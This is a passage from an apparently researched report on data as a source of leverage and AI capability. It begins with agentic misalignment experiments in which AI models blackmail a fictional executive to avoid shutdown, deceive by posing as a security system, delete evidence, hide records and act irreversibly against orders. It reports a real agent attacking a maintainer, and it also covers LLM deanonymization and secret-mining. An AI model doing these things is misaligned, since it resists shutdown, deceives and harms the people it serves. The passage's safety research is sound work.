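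The models learned of the affair from context data, and that one damaging fact was enough to support the threat. Someone holding the executive's archive would use it the same way, except that in the experiment the model both found the secret and wrote the threat.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 revealed the affair instead of using it for blackmail. It emailed the executive's wife, posing as an automated security system and falsely claiming that company policy required the disclosure. This gave up any chance of bargaining, although it might have caused enough disruption to delay the shutdown.

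### Was the test too contrived?

One could object that the researchers set up the scenario to produce blackmail. They put emails about an employee's affair and a same-day shutdown in the same mailbox, and they gave the model few other ways to prevent the shutdown. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real situations usually offer better alternatives.

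They still considered the results worrying because models from competing companies behaved so similarly that a mistake by one company was an unlikely cause. But the models were also all influenced by the stories people write about AI. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that a model in this situation treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as science fiction often would. In a related test where an AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

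This explanation supports the critics' view, because it suggests that the drama of the scenario contributed to the result. It offers less reassurance to companies that use AI models, because a real executive who received such an email would face the same threat whether the model was completing a story or pursuing a goal.

Another objection is that models may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to say whether the scenario was real. It attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the scenario was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. This suggests an obviously artificial scenario would make blackmail look rarer than it is. However, the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

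The test also lacked protections that a company could use. Benjamin Wright, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that it did not include monitoring by people or by other AI models, which could catch such emails before they are sent. Telling a model not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced blackmail from 96% to 37%. At the time, the researchers knew of no such case outside experiments.

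### How training changed the result

Newer Claude models do much better on this test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly, meaning it never attempts blackmail.

Kutasov and colleagues studied how training changed the average rate at which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar situations reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for refusing reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set with 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

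Another dataset did as well with only 3 million tokens, although none of its scenarios resembled the tests. In it, users describe their own ethical dilemmas and the model gives careful advice. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

This dataset is a twentieth the size of the executive's email archive, but a small set of well-chosen text like this can largely determine whether a model makes threats.

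In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI also reduced the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%. Anthropic has released only two models trained on scenarios similar to the test, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never attempted blackmail, but it misbehaved much more than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it was trained on. A perfect blackmail score is therefore weaker evidence of how these two models would behave in other situations.

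These methods may not work for everyone. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to follow three versions of a constitution. The models learned its preferences, such as favoring certain American cheeses, but on the agentic misalignment test, two of the three took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model, and the third took them about as often. The constitutions were shorter and stranger than Anthropic's, so this isn't a direct replication, but it shows that teaching a model a set of principles doesn't automatically prevent blackmail.

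### An outside check

Anthropic designed the test, trained the Claude models and reported their scores, so outside results are valuable. *From 8B to Frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a rerun with 22 models from nine developers. The rerun tested each model 100 times under each set of instructions, and GPT-4o judged whether each response was blackmail. The table shows some of the results, including those from runs where the instructions told the model not to endanger human safety.

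| Model | Blackmail rate, ordinary instructions | Blackmail rate, safety instructions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 9% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 72% | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |

Google's newer Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted blackmail in 95% of runs and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 in 71%. The improvement in Claude and GPT models is therefore not a general result of greater capability. Among DeepSeek's models, the rate under ordinary instructions rose from one version to the next.

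Blackmail didn't require a very capable model, either. Google's Gemma 3 12B attempted it in 28% of runs, sometimes more skillfully than a model about six times as large. In one message, it posed as another employee and mentioned the executive's wife by name without making an explicit threat. Ministral 8B, which is smaller still, went from 18% to 68% when its instructions explicitly allowed all strategies, including using personal information. Two other small models rarely attempted blackmail, apparently because they couldn't carry out a coherent plan. Since a model that anyone can download can often write the threat, the secret is harder to obtain than the model.

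The models may have scored zero partly because they recognized the test. In its answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scenario as a test, and a reader of the post suggested this might explain its low rate. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence for this from an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed the model's internal activity that represents being tested, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. That is still far below Opus 4's 96%, so if the suppression worked well, recognizing the test explains at most a small part of the improvement.

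Developers have also had plenty of time to study this well-known test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tried to use the blackmail scenario to test a new way of structuring a model's reasoning, but the models already refused, or were still working toward what looked like a refusal when they reached the length limit, so there was no bad behavior to reduce. The paper calls for "harder, less-public scenarios". But publicity alone can't be enough to make models pass, because the scenario was just as public when Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro failed it.

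### Finding leverage for somebody else

In the original test, the model used the secret for its own purposes. A person might also ask a model to find leverage over someone, which is closer to how a government or a criminal would use it. In 2026, Lynch and colleagues looked for new kinds of harmful behavior, using another AI model to play the people in each scenario, and found two cases of this.

In the first, a board member asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to help win the vote of a colleague, Raj, on an executive's pay. When the board member asked for confidential material about Raj, Gemini searched the company's files and found a note about an inquiry into his undisclosed relationship with a former subordinate. The note prohibited using it in board discussions or mentioning it to Raj. Gemini told the board member they would have "immense leverage" and drafted a message that would look harmless to other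 people but that Raj would understand as a threat.

In the second, a man asked Gemini to search files his ex-wife had left on a shared laptop for anything that might help him in their divorce settlement. Gemini's reasoning mentioned the ethical problem, but the model still summarized her finances and medical debts, and left out details that would reveal where the information came from. It then deleted the evidence when he asked.

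Lynch and colleagues give no rates for these two cases. They were searching for failures and kept adjusting the scenarios until they found some, so the transcripts show that Gemini can behave this way but not how often it would. They found large differences between models in a related scenario, in which a founder wants help hiding from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. In 20 runs per model, DeepSeek V4 altered company records to hide evidence every time, GPT-5.5 did so 13 times and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

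In other runs of that scenario, GPT-5.5 warned the investors from the founder's own laptop after he had told it to stop acting. It disclosed information that could ruin him instead of using it to demand something. Lynch and colleagues also count this as a failure, because the model took an irreversible step without permission and could have been wrong about him. An AI system with access to someone's secrets can therefore harm that person without threatening them.

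In one real incident, an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. This is the closest real case to the blackmail experiments, but the agent published the attack instead of threatening to, so it had used up most of whatever leverage it had before the volunteer could respond.

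### Making a threat and getting what it demands

The 96% blackmail rate is the share of runs in which the model made a threat. Kyle Johnson is a character in a set of emails, and nobody measured whether a real person in his position would give in.

Many probably wouldn't. Johnson could delete the model immediately, which would stop it from emailing anybody unless it had already scheduled the messages. If he canceled the wipe, he would risk further demands. He might also confess to his wife, or show the email to the company's security team, who would then have an even better reason to shut the model down.

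Johnson might not be able to stop the wipe, either. In a transcript that Kutasov and colleagues published, the model wrote that the company's chief executive and chief technology officer had both approved it. Even if Johnson were frightened enough to cancel the wipe, the two executives could order someone else to carry it out.

The test also doesn't show how much the secret helped. That would require comparing how often the shutdown gets canceled when the model knows about the affair with how often it gets canceled when the model can only argue its case. With a blackmail rate of 96%, the secret could be nearly worthless (if a good argument worked 10% of the time and a threat 12%) or very valuable (if the threat worked half the time).

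Researchers could measure part of this without using anyone's real secrets. Suppose participants receive $20 and would lose $10 of it if an AI model revealed a certain number. The model can demand a payment to keep the number hidden. If the chances of exposure were the same as in the earlier threat example, participants should be willing to pay up to $7. The experiment would show whether people actually behave this way, and whether a more capable model can get them to pay more to protect the same secret. The stakes would be much lower than in real blackmail, where a victim might lose a marriage.

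The persuasion experiments measure how real people respond, but only in low-stakes tasks that wouldn't make anyone lose a job or a friend. Participants changed their scores on a 100-point scale, rated how convincing a message was, said what they would pay or donate, or made a decision about a fictional city.

Small effects can still matter if they reach enough people. A political campaign that talks with ten million voters might value an extra 0.43 points, even though most of the effect would probably fade within a month. The same 0.43 points would be useless to someone who needs one executive to sign a contract, who would gain more from a secret that has a real chance of swaying that executive, even if it would sway nobody else.

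Controlling an institution is harder than persuading or blackmailing one person. A board vote involves several people, and their lawyers, colleagues and shareholders can object to a decision or reverse it. A blackmailer might need leverage over several members at once, and each target is another person who could go to the police. No experiment has tested whether an AI model could control such a group, even for one meeting.

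## Capability tests: turning one kind of data into the other

In the blackmail experiments, researchers put the secret in a mailbox that the model could read. A more capable model might not need this help, because it could work out damaging facts from public text or find a way into the mailbox. It would then be turning capability into leverage. A developer can also turn leverage into capability by using data about people to improve a model, for example at predicting how people will behave.

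If capability easily converts into leverage, a government with an excellent model has less need to collect files on foreign officials.

### Inferring facts from ordinary text

Someone who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn" probably lives in Melbourne, a city known for this traffic rule. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested how well language models infer such personal details from online comments. They collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and spent about 112 hours labeling the users' age, income, place of birth and five other attributes. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, with the highest accuracy on sex (98%) and the lowest on income (63%). Using GPT-4 cost about a hundredth as much as the human labeling.

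The researchers inferred the labels themselves, the users never confirmed them, and the test counted only labels the researchers were fairly sure of. The test therefore can't show whether a model notices things a careful reader would miss. The comments also came from forums where people were likely to mention personal details.

Removing obvious clues reduced GPT-4's accuracy less than one might expect. After a commercial tool deleted place names, dates, organizations and similar details, GPT-4 still got 55% of locations right, down from 86%. For the inferences that people found hardest, accuracy fell only from 69% to 62%, although judging by the percentages, this was probably a difference of one answer out of 13.

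More capable models inferred more attributes correctly from the same comments. Llama-2 7B, a small open model, got 51% right, and Llama-2 70B, which has ten times as many parameters, got 66%.

### Putting the names back

A person's age and home city give little leverage, but together with other details they may reveal who wrote an anonymous post. This weakens the anonymity test described earlier, under which data without names is useless to a blackmailer.

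In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models can identify people in this way. For ethical reasons, they mostly avoided accounts whose owners were anonymous. Instead, they removed the names from accounts whose owners had identified themselves, or split one person's posts into two profiles and tested whether a model could match them. The model could decline to guess.

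| Task | Possible matches | People correctly identified | Guesses that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name users of the technology forum Hacker News | Anyone on the web | 67% of 338 | 90% |
| Name scientists from interview transcripts | Anyone on the web | 9 of 33 | 82% |
| Match a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | About 89,000 | 45% of 987 | 99% |
| Match Reddit users by the films they discuss | 9,781 | 2.8% | 99% |
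| Match Reddit users' comments from before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | About a third of 5,000 | 99% |

An older method that compares lists of attributes found only 0.1% of the LinkedIn users at the same precision. The two web searches cost $1 to $4 per person, so investigating 10,000 people would cost $10,000 to $40,000. Lermen and colleagues note that the models rely on clues a skilled investigator would also recognize, so the main change is in cost.

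The results depend heavily on how much a person has written. In the film test, with a looser standard of 90% precision, the model identified 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both profiles and 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten. People who link their forum account to their real name probably reveal more than people who are trying to hide, so Lermen and colleagues expect lower success rates on truly anonymous accounts. The models may also have seen some of the forum posts in training.

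False matches are a bigger problem when most people have no account to find. Suppose a company looks for its employees' anonymous Hacker News accounts, and only 100 of its 10,000 employees have one. At the success rate in the LinkedIn test, it would find 45 of them. The model in that test made a wrong match for about 0.46% of the profiles. At the same rate, it would link about 45 of the 9,900 employees without an account to posts they never wrote, so half of the matches would be wrong.

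A stricter standard for guessing would reduce these errors. Lermen and colleagues estimate that a model could identify 9% of the Reddit users who had a match, with 90% of its guesses correct, even if only one profile in 10,000 had one. But that would require a false-match rate of about one in a million, and they tested only 5,000 profiles without a match, which is far too few to measure such a low rate.

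### Private files and software flaws

A model can also find secrets in private files it is given. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, sorted the Enron emails by employee and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe everyone each employee wrote to. From one man's emails, the model worked out that he was married and having an affair with a coworker. It could infer this by combining hints from many messages, even if none mentioned the affair explicitly.

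Only that model found the affair reliably, and running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars. At the 2026 prices given earlier, having a model read each Enron email once would cost roughly $40 to $1,300. Cheaper models were already good at simpler searches. They found over 600 passwords in the emails, and more than 95% of their finds were correct. A conventional tool found about 300, of which just under 70% were correct.

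These searches begin after an intruder has gotten into the computer. A capable model can also help an intruder get in, by finding software flaws that nobody has reported. Carlini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet check the code of 200 little-used browser extensions. It reported flaws in 54, of which 19 were real and three were serious. The model cost $270 to run, or about $14 per real flaw, not counting the time people spent checking its reports.

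In 2025, Carlini and colleagues thought that models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software. By 2026 this had changed, and Claude Mythos Preview was finding such flaws.

This is a purer case of conversion than identifying a Reddit user, because the model needs only the software and no data about the organization it makes vulnerable. But the software's developer can run a similar model and fix the flaw first, so the advantage depends on having a better model than the defenders or using one sooner.

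### Simulating a particular person

Information about people can also make a model better at predicting them. Researchers call a model a digital twin when it uses information about a particular person to answer questions as that person would.

The best-known experiment is by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions, and the participants also completed surveys. Models then predicted their answers to other questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey. The researchers have since repeated the predictions with newer models:

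| Prediction | Information about the person | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | None | 35% |
| Most common answer among participants | None | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Demographics, such as age and gender | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model | Interview and surveys | 69.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained on other participants' answers | Demographics | 62.2% |
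| Qwen3.5-27B, trained on other participants' answers | Interview and surveys | 75.2% |
| The same person's answers two weeks later | | 79.5% |

The first version of the experiment reported a score of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this means the simulations reproduced people's answers 85% as well as the people themselves did after two weeks. Claude Opus 5.5 now scores 92% on this measure. But always giving the most common answer scores 75%, so the measure makes the simulations look more individual than they are.

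*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found much less benefit from personal information. The researchers gave models people's answers to over 500 questions to create digital twins, then compared the twins with the same people in 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. A prediction that missed by a sixth of the answer scale scored 0.833. On average, the twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for models that knew only demographics, 0.734 for models that knew nothing about the person, and 0.629 for random answers.

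The twins were somewhat better at ranking people, for instance by how willing they would be to share an article. The correlation with people's real answers was 0.20, which accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people, compared with 0.15 using demographics alone. Replacing GPT-4.1 with newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not improve the overall result.

The two experiments used different kinds of questions. Park's interviews contained the answers to about one in ten of the survey questions, and gave some basis for inferring another four in ten. Peng's participants did new tasks that often had little to do with their earlier answers. A file on someone therefore seems to help mostly with questions close to what is already in it. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested personality questionnaires, also warns that a model can have a low average error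 just by predicting values near the population average.

Someone negotiating with the executive would care most about how well a model predicts choices that involve money. Park and colleagues had participants play five economic games for real payments, such as deciding how much money to share with another player. Personal information made little difference to the predictions. The average error was 0.29 with the interview and surveys, 0.27 with demographics alone, and 0.28 when predicting that everyone would make the average choice. Records of the executive's past deals might work better than an interview about their life, but neither experiment tested anything like that.

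Peng and colleagues' digital twins missed the average human answer by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error expected from asking only ten people. They missed by this much even though a whole population should be easier to predict than individuals, since errors about individuals can cancel out. The twins' answers also varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 comparisons.

Training on many people's answers can reduce such errors. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes models trained on 2.9 million answers from 210 social science experiments. The models matched the spread of human answers in new studies 12% to 13% better than GPT-4o did. This training clearly turned data about people into capability, without requiring anyone's name. The reward model in the persuasion experiments was a similar case.

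### What a model remembers from training

If a developer trains a model on a large collection of private emails and then releases the model without the emails, the model might contain only a knowledge of business English, or it might also contain secrets that a stranger could extract.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model can store by training small models on random sequences. These contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter, however much data they were trained on. (A bit is the information in one coin flip.) The figure depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits in a similar test, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits for stored facts.

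At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 29 billion bits. If it trains on FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, it has room for 0.002 bits per token, or about 0.6 bits for a 300-token email. Memorizing a password of eight random letters and digits takes 48 bits. A model lowers its average loss more by storing grammar and common facts, which help it predict millions of passages, than by storing a password that appears once.

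Morris and colleagues also tested this on real text from FineWeb, after carefully removing duplicates. They gave each model the beginning of a passage and checked whether it produced the rest word for word. Models trained on very little text could do this for every passage. Models trained on more text succeeded less often on passages from their training data, until their success rate was almost the same as on passages they had never seen. The few remaining successes came from ordinary prediction, like completing a familiar phrase.

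The largest model in the study had 1.5 billion parameters, so the argument from limited room is weaker for today's leading models, which are much larger. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 32 trillion tokens, would have room for about 34 bits per email. That is a few percent of what a typical email contains, but it would be enough for a phone number if the model stored only that. An average is also a poor guide to how much a model stores of the most memorable passages.

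A model is much more likely to memorize a fact that appears many times in its training data. Staab and colleagues cite earlier research in which memorization rose steadily with both repetition and model size. This makes training a poor way to collect secrets, because a fact that appears on hundreds of web pages is usually not secret. Private email is a partial exception, since people quote earlier messages when they reply, and one confession may appear in a dozen emails. Removing duplicates before training reduces this risk.

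The risk is also higher when the training set is small. The executive's entire archive contains roughly 170 million bits of information, at the loss the scaling law predicts for a large model. A model with 8 billion parameters can store more than a hundred times that. If the executive's company trained such a model on the archive repeatedly, perhaps to help employees write emails, the model could store much of it. The best adapter in the earlier Enron experiment recalled most of its facts after this kind of focused training.

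Even then, a stranger would have trouble telling whether the model had memorized a secret or made it up. Morris and colleagues point out that people can get a language model to produce almost any text, so the output alone does not prove the model memorized it. A blackmailer who asks a model about the executive's hidden losses may get a convincing story about losses that never happened. Someone with the archive can search it and find the original email.

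### Can a better model replace a dossier?

If a model can find leverage data whenever someone needs it, a stored dossier should be worth less and the model more. Park's experiment allows a rough test of this. Claude Opus 5.5 with only demographics got 60.4% of the answers right, hardly better than always giving the most common answer. The smaller Qwen3.5-27B, with interviews and surveys, got 69.0%. Giving Claude the same data raised its score by 12 points, while switching from Qwen to Claude with that data added only 4. For predicting these people's opinions, the dossier improved accuracy about three times as much as the better model did.

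The Reddit experiment seems to show the opposite, because every model read the same comments and the share of correct guesses rose from 51% for the weakest model mentioned to 85.5% for GPT-4. A better model helps a lot if the text contains clues that a weaker one misses, but it can't make up for having no text. Much of what a dossier once contained, such as a person's employer, hobbies and old forum accounts, leaves traces online. A model can now collect that information again for a few dollars, and it will be more current than what is in an old file.

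Better models reduce the value of a finished profile that anyone could compile from public sources, but for the same reason they may increase the value of raw private records that nobody has had time to read. Finding the Enron affair used to mean reading thousands of dull emails, and few blackmailers would have bothered. Once models can do that reading with little effort, an agency that copied a million mailboxes ten years ago can search all of them for secrets that still matter.

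Leverage from a widely available model also has little exclusivity value. Lermen and colleagues used only models that anyone could pay to use. If one blackmailer can connect the executive to an embarrassing anonymous account, so can ten others, and the executive would pay little for any one blackmailer's silence. Someone with a much better model than everyone else could keep such discoveries exclusive, but only until others had good enough models.

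How much mistakes matter depends on what the holder wants to do. Carlini and colleagues observe that a criminal who attacks many targets loses only 10% of the value if 10% of the attempts fail. A blackmailer with a single target has to be right, and even a correct inference may not be enough, because an executive can deny a model's guess about an affair more easily than an email that proves it.

Some facts leave no trace that an outsider can read. A random password of 12 letters and digits has about 3 × 10²¹ possible values, and information about its owner doesn't narrow them down. The lowest price the executive will accept may never have been written down, and the economic games suggest that a simulation would guess it poorly. Learning such facts requires access, through a break-in, an informant, or a legal order to a phone company or hospital.

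A more capable model can sometimes gain that access by finding a software flaw. But this works only if the fact is on a computer that the intruder can reach, and each break-in may alert the target. If two executives agreed on a walk to hide a loss and never wrote it down, even the best model could not discover the agreement unless one of them disclosed it.

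## Three cases: stolen personnel files, China's data lead and Ukraine's drone footage

Governments hold far more of both kinds of data than one executive's email contains. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers had copied the private files of millions of its employees. In 2018 a prominent investor predicted that China's huge supply of data would make it an AI power. Since 2026 Ukraine has let allies train AI models on footage from its war with Russia.

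A single case can disprove a sweeping claim, such as "the country with the most data always wins." But it can't show how much the data contributed, because nobody can see what its holder would have achieved without it.

### The US personnel files

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) manages the US government's workforce. In 2015 it also held the background investigations of people who had applied for security clearances. Hackers broke in twice and took the personnel records of 4.2 million current and former employees, and background investigation records on 21.5 million people. Defense One's *Second OPM Hack Stole Data of 21.5M People, Including Biometric* (2015) reports that about 3.6 million people were in both groups, so the hacks affected about 22.1 million people in total. Infosecurity Magazine's *OPM Comes Clean* names China as the suspected culprit.

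Of the 21.5 million, 19.7 million had applied for an investigation and most of the rest were their spouses or partners, according to an OPM statement in HSDL's *OPM Data Breach*. The records covered people's past addresses, jobs, relatives, business contacts, health, debts and any criminal history. Some included notes from investigators' interviews. OPM first thought the hackers had taken 1.1 million people's fingerprints. In September, OPM (2015) raised its estimate to 5.6 million after finding more fingerprints in archived records.

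These files have little value for training a general model. If each contains 5,000 tokens, which is only a guess, they total about 108 billion tokens, or 0.7% of FineWeb. Under the scaling law, that much extra text would lower a large model's loss by about 0.0001. The files would probably lower it by less, because they repeat the same form millions of times.

The files describe debts, illnesses and arrests, but they are less useful for blackmail than they might seem because the applicants had told the government most of this themselves. Investigators ask about such things partly to find out what a foreign spy could use against someone. Threatening to tell an official's employer about a gambling debt has no force if the official has already reported it to that employer. The official may still fear a spouse or a newspaper finding out, so a threat to expose the debt could still work, but it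 is weaker than the same threat against a company executive who has told nobody.

There is no publicly confirmed case of anyone using the files for blackmail. In July 2015 OPM's director said there was "no information to suggest any misuse", according to SecurityWeek, but that was only weeks after the theft was discovered. Successful blackmail also tends to stay hidden, because neither the victim nor the blackmailer wants to reveal it. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

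More public evidence suggests that the files helped to identify American spies, although nearly all of it comes from unnamed officials. The Washington Post reported in September 2015 that the CIA had pulled officers out of the US embassy in Beijing as a precaution. The stolen files covered State Department employees but not CIA officers, whose background files the CIA kept itself. Because CIA officers often pose as diplomats, anyone on the embassy's staff list who was missing from the State Department files might be a spy.

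This method needs a nearly complete collection. Suppose an embassy lists 200 diplomats, 10 of whom are really CIA officers. If the stolen files cover 95% of the real diplomats, about 20 people on the list are missing from the files, and half of them are spies. If the files cover only 50%, about 105 people are missing, and fewer than one in ten is a spy. Even the dullest file helps because it rules somebody out, whereas most of the executive's emails added nothing to a blackmailer's leverage.

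In 2020, Foreign Policy reported that Chinese intelligence had been quickly identifying undercover CIA officers who flew into African and European countries. Former US officials thought it did this by combining several stolen data sets, including OPM's. The background files from OPM may have helped later, but they can't explain the earliest cases, because the officials first noticed the pattern in about 2013 and the hackers copied the files in 2014.

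The government offered everyone affected, and their minor children, free protection against identity theft. Congress later extended this until at least September 2026. The protection helps if a thief opens a credit card in an employee's name, but it does nothing against a foreign intelligence service. The government moved background investigations to the Defense Department in 2019 and has since restricted bulk sales of Americans' personal data to China, but neither step can recover the stolen files.

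Withdrawing officers from Beijing limited the harm, but the CIA lost the work they would have done there. If the report is right, the thieves benefited without threatening anyone or even showing that they had read the files. The withdrawal shows that American officials feared the officers would be identified, but it doesn't show that China had identified them.

The stolen fingerprints will stay useful the longest. In 2015, OPM said experts considered the ability to misuse them "limited" but warned that this could change with technology. It set up a group that included the FBI and intelligence agencies to study the risk. A border post with a fingerprint scanner could, for example, match a traveler using a false name to an old clearance application. Someone who applied for a clearance at 25 in 2014 might still be traveling for the government in 2050.

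Other parts of the files lose value as people pay off debts, change jobs or retire, although some people who were junior analysts in 2014 now hold senior positions. Language models have also made the files much easier to read. At ten minutes a file, about 1,800 people would need a year to read all 21.5 million. A language model could read them all for about $15,000 to $540,000, assuming 5,000 tokens a file and the prices given earlier.

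### China's predicted data lead

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, compared data to oil in *AI Superpowers* (2018) and wrote that "China is the new Saudi Arabia." He thought researchers had already made the main discoveries behind modern AI, and that success would now depend on applying them, which requires plenty of data more than brilliant scientists. Chinese consumers were using their phones to pay for meals, taxis and shared bicycles, and each payment left a record.

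CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, examined this argument for military AI in *Messier than Oil* (2020). It concluded that comparing how much raw data two countries produce is a poor way to judge which has an advantage. Data becomes useful for a particular application only after someone has stored it digitally, cleaned it, labeled it and prepared it for training. A country that does this first for submarine recognition can move faster on that application, even if its rival has far more consumer data. CSET expected China's commercial data to give it little military advantage, because armed forces need data from the environments where they operate.

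The US Navy illustrates the difference between producing data and having data to train on. *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that Navy warships produce about 150 terabytes of sensor readings a day. The chief technology officer of the Navy's surface forces said the Navy captures only "minuscule percentages" of this, too little to train a model.

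Even for a single task, a larger population would help less than the oil comparison implies. China has about four times as many people as the United States. Judging by Bing's records, if it had four times as much data, its click-through rate would be less than one percentage point higher. In Jones and Tonetti's model, with their guess of η = 0.06, four times the data raises output by 9%. Both figures illustrate how diminishing returns limit the benefit of having much more data, but neither is an estimate for China.

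By 2026, China had not taken the lead in general AI models. Chinese models had caught up a good deal since 2023 on SCSP's benchmark index, but Kimi K3 was still 5 points behind Claude Fable 5.

This doesn't prove that China's data was useless, because American companies have other advantages. Steckler and Winter-Levy say that Google alone controls roughly a quarter of the world's computing power, and that US AI firms attracted 75% of all AI investment last year. The United States has also restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. With equal access to chips, Chinese companies might have been ahead, and their data might have been one of the reasons.

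Distillation further complicates the comparison because it may have narrowed the gap. It also raises a question about Lee's comparison of China to Saudi Arabia, which has no need to smuggle in oil. If Anthropic's accusations are true, Chinese companies had plenty of consumer records but wanted Claude's examples of good code and careful reasoning. However, they may simply have found it cheaper to copy such examples than to produce their own, and a company with excellent data might do the same.

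Lee was also writing before large language models became important. Payment records and street-camera footage are more likely to improve shopping apps and face recognition than a model's score in mathematics, and SCSP's index provides little evidence about those applications. The outcome is evidence against the idea that a large population guarantees a lead in AI generally, but it doesn't show whether Chinese data gave Chinese companies a lead in the products Lee had in mind.

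CSET's argument has proved more accurate, but not entirely. CSET held that commercial data and models transfer poorly to military uses, yet Steckler and Winter-Levy report that armed forces increasingly use large language models to prioritize targets and support decisions. Those models learned mostly from the open internet, and although combat data would probably improve them, they are evidently useful without it. This doesn't support the prediction of a Chinese data lead, since American companies can train on the open internet too.

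These records may also have given China's government leverage data about individuals. A payment history shows where an identified person was and whom they paid, which can help the police find a dissident even if the history never improves a model.

### Ukraine's drone footage

Ukraine has far fewer chips than the United States or China, but it has recorded more than four years of a war fought largely with drones. In January 2026 its new defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, described this data as one of the country's "cards" in negotiations, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train AI*. In March the government adopted rules that let Ukrainian companies and foreign partners train models on the data without direct access to sensitive databases, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real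 battlefield*.

The ministry's platform, Avengers Labs, contains about 5 million video frames with tanks, artillery, soldiers or drones labeled. A company chooses the kind of target its weapon should recognize and trains a model on matching frames inside a closed computer system, but it can't download the frames. Once the model is accurate enough, the company can install it in a drone. Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, which summarizes a New York Times report, says access is free but companies must license the resulting software to the Ukrainian army.

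About 30 Ukrainian companies use the platform, according to the same summary. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Ukraine announced a similar partnership with Germany in April and signed an agreement with Britain in August. The British defense ministry is inviting up to a dozen companies to propose projects.

The footage is non-rival, so Ukraine loses nothing by admitting another ally, but it does need to keep Russia out. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* lists the conditions for joining, which exclude companies with Russian owners, managers or subsidiaries. Economists use the term "club good" for something that members can share but outsiders can't use.

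At 30 frames a second, five million frames would make about 46 hours of video, while Ukraine has millions of hours of drone footage. But the frames come from tens of thousands of flights, so they show many more places and situations than 46 hours of continuous filming would. People have also labeled them, and CSET considered that kind of preparation more important than volume.

The footage could also help Russia attack the people who filmed it. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Ukraine anonymizes the data and delays its release to protect personnel who are still fighting. The delay works because a drone team's position may be useless to an enemy once the team has moved, while a picture of a tank in the snow can still train a model next winter.

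A detection system trained on the frames processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70% of enemy targets in real time, according to the Ukrainian ministry. The 70% figure means little without the number of false alarms, because a system that flagged every object would find every target. The head of one company that used the platform claims a false-alarm rate below 5% during training, according to Fakti.bg. Neither figure shows how much the Ukrainian footage helped. Measuring that would require testing the same model after training it on other pictures of tanks.

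### A supply that partners keep needing

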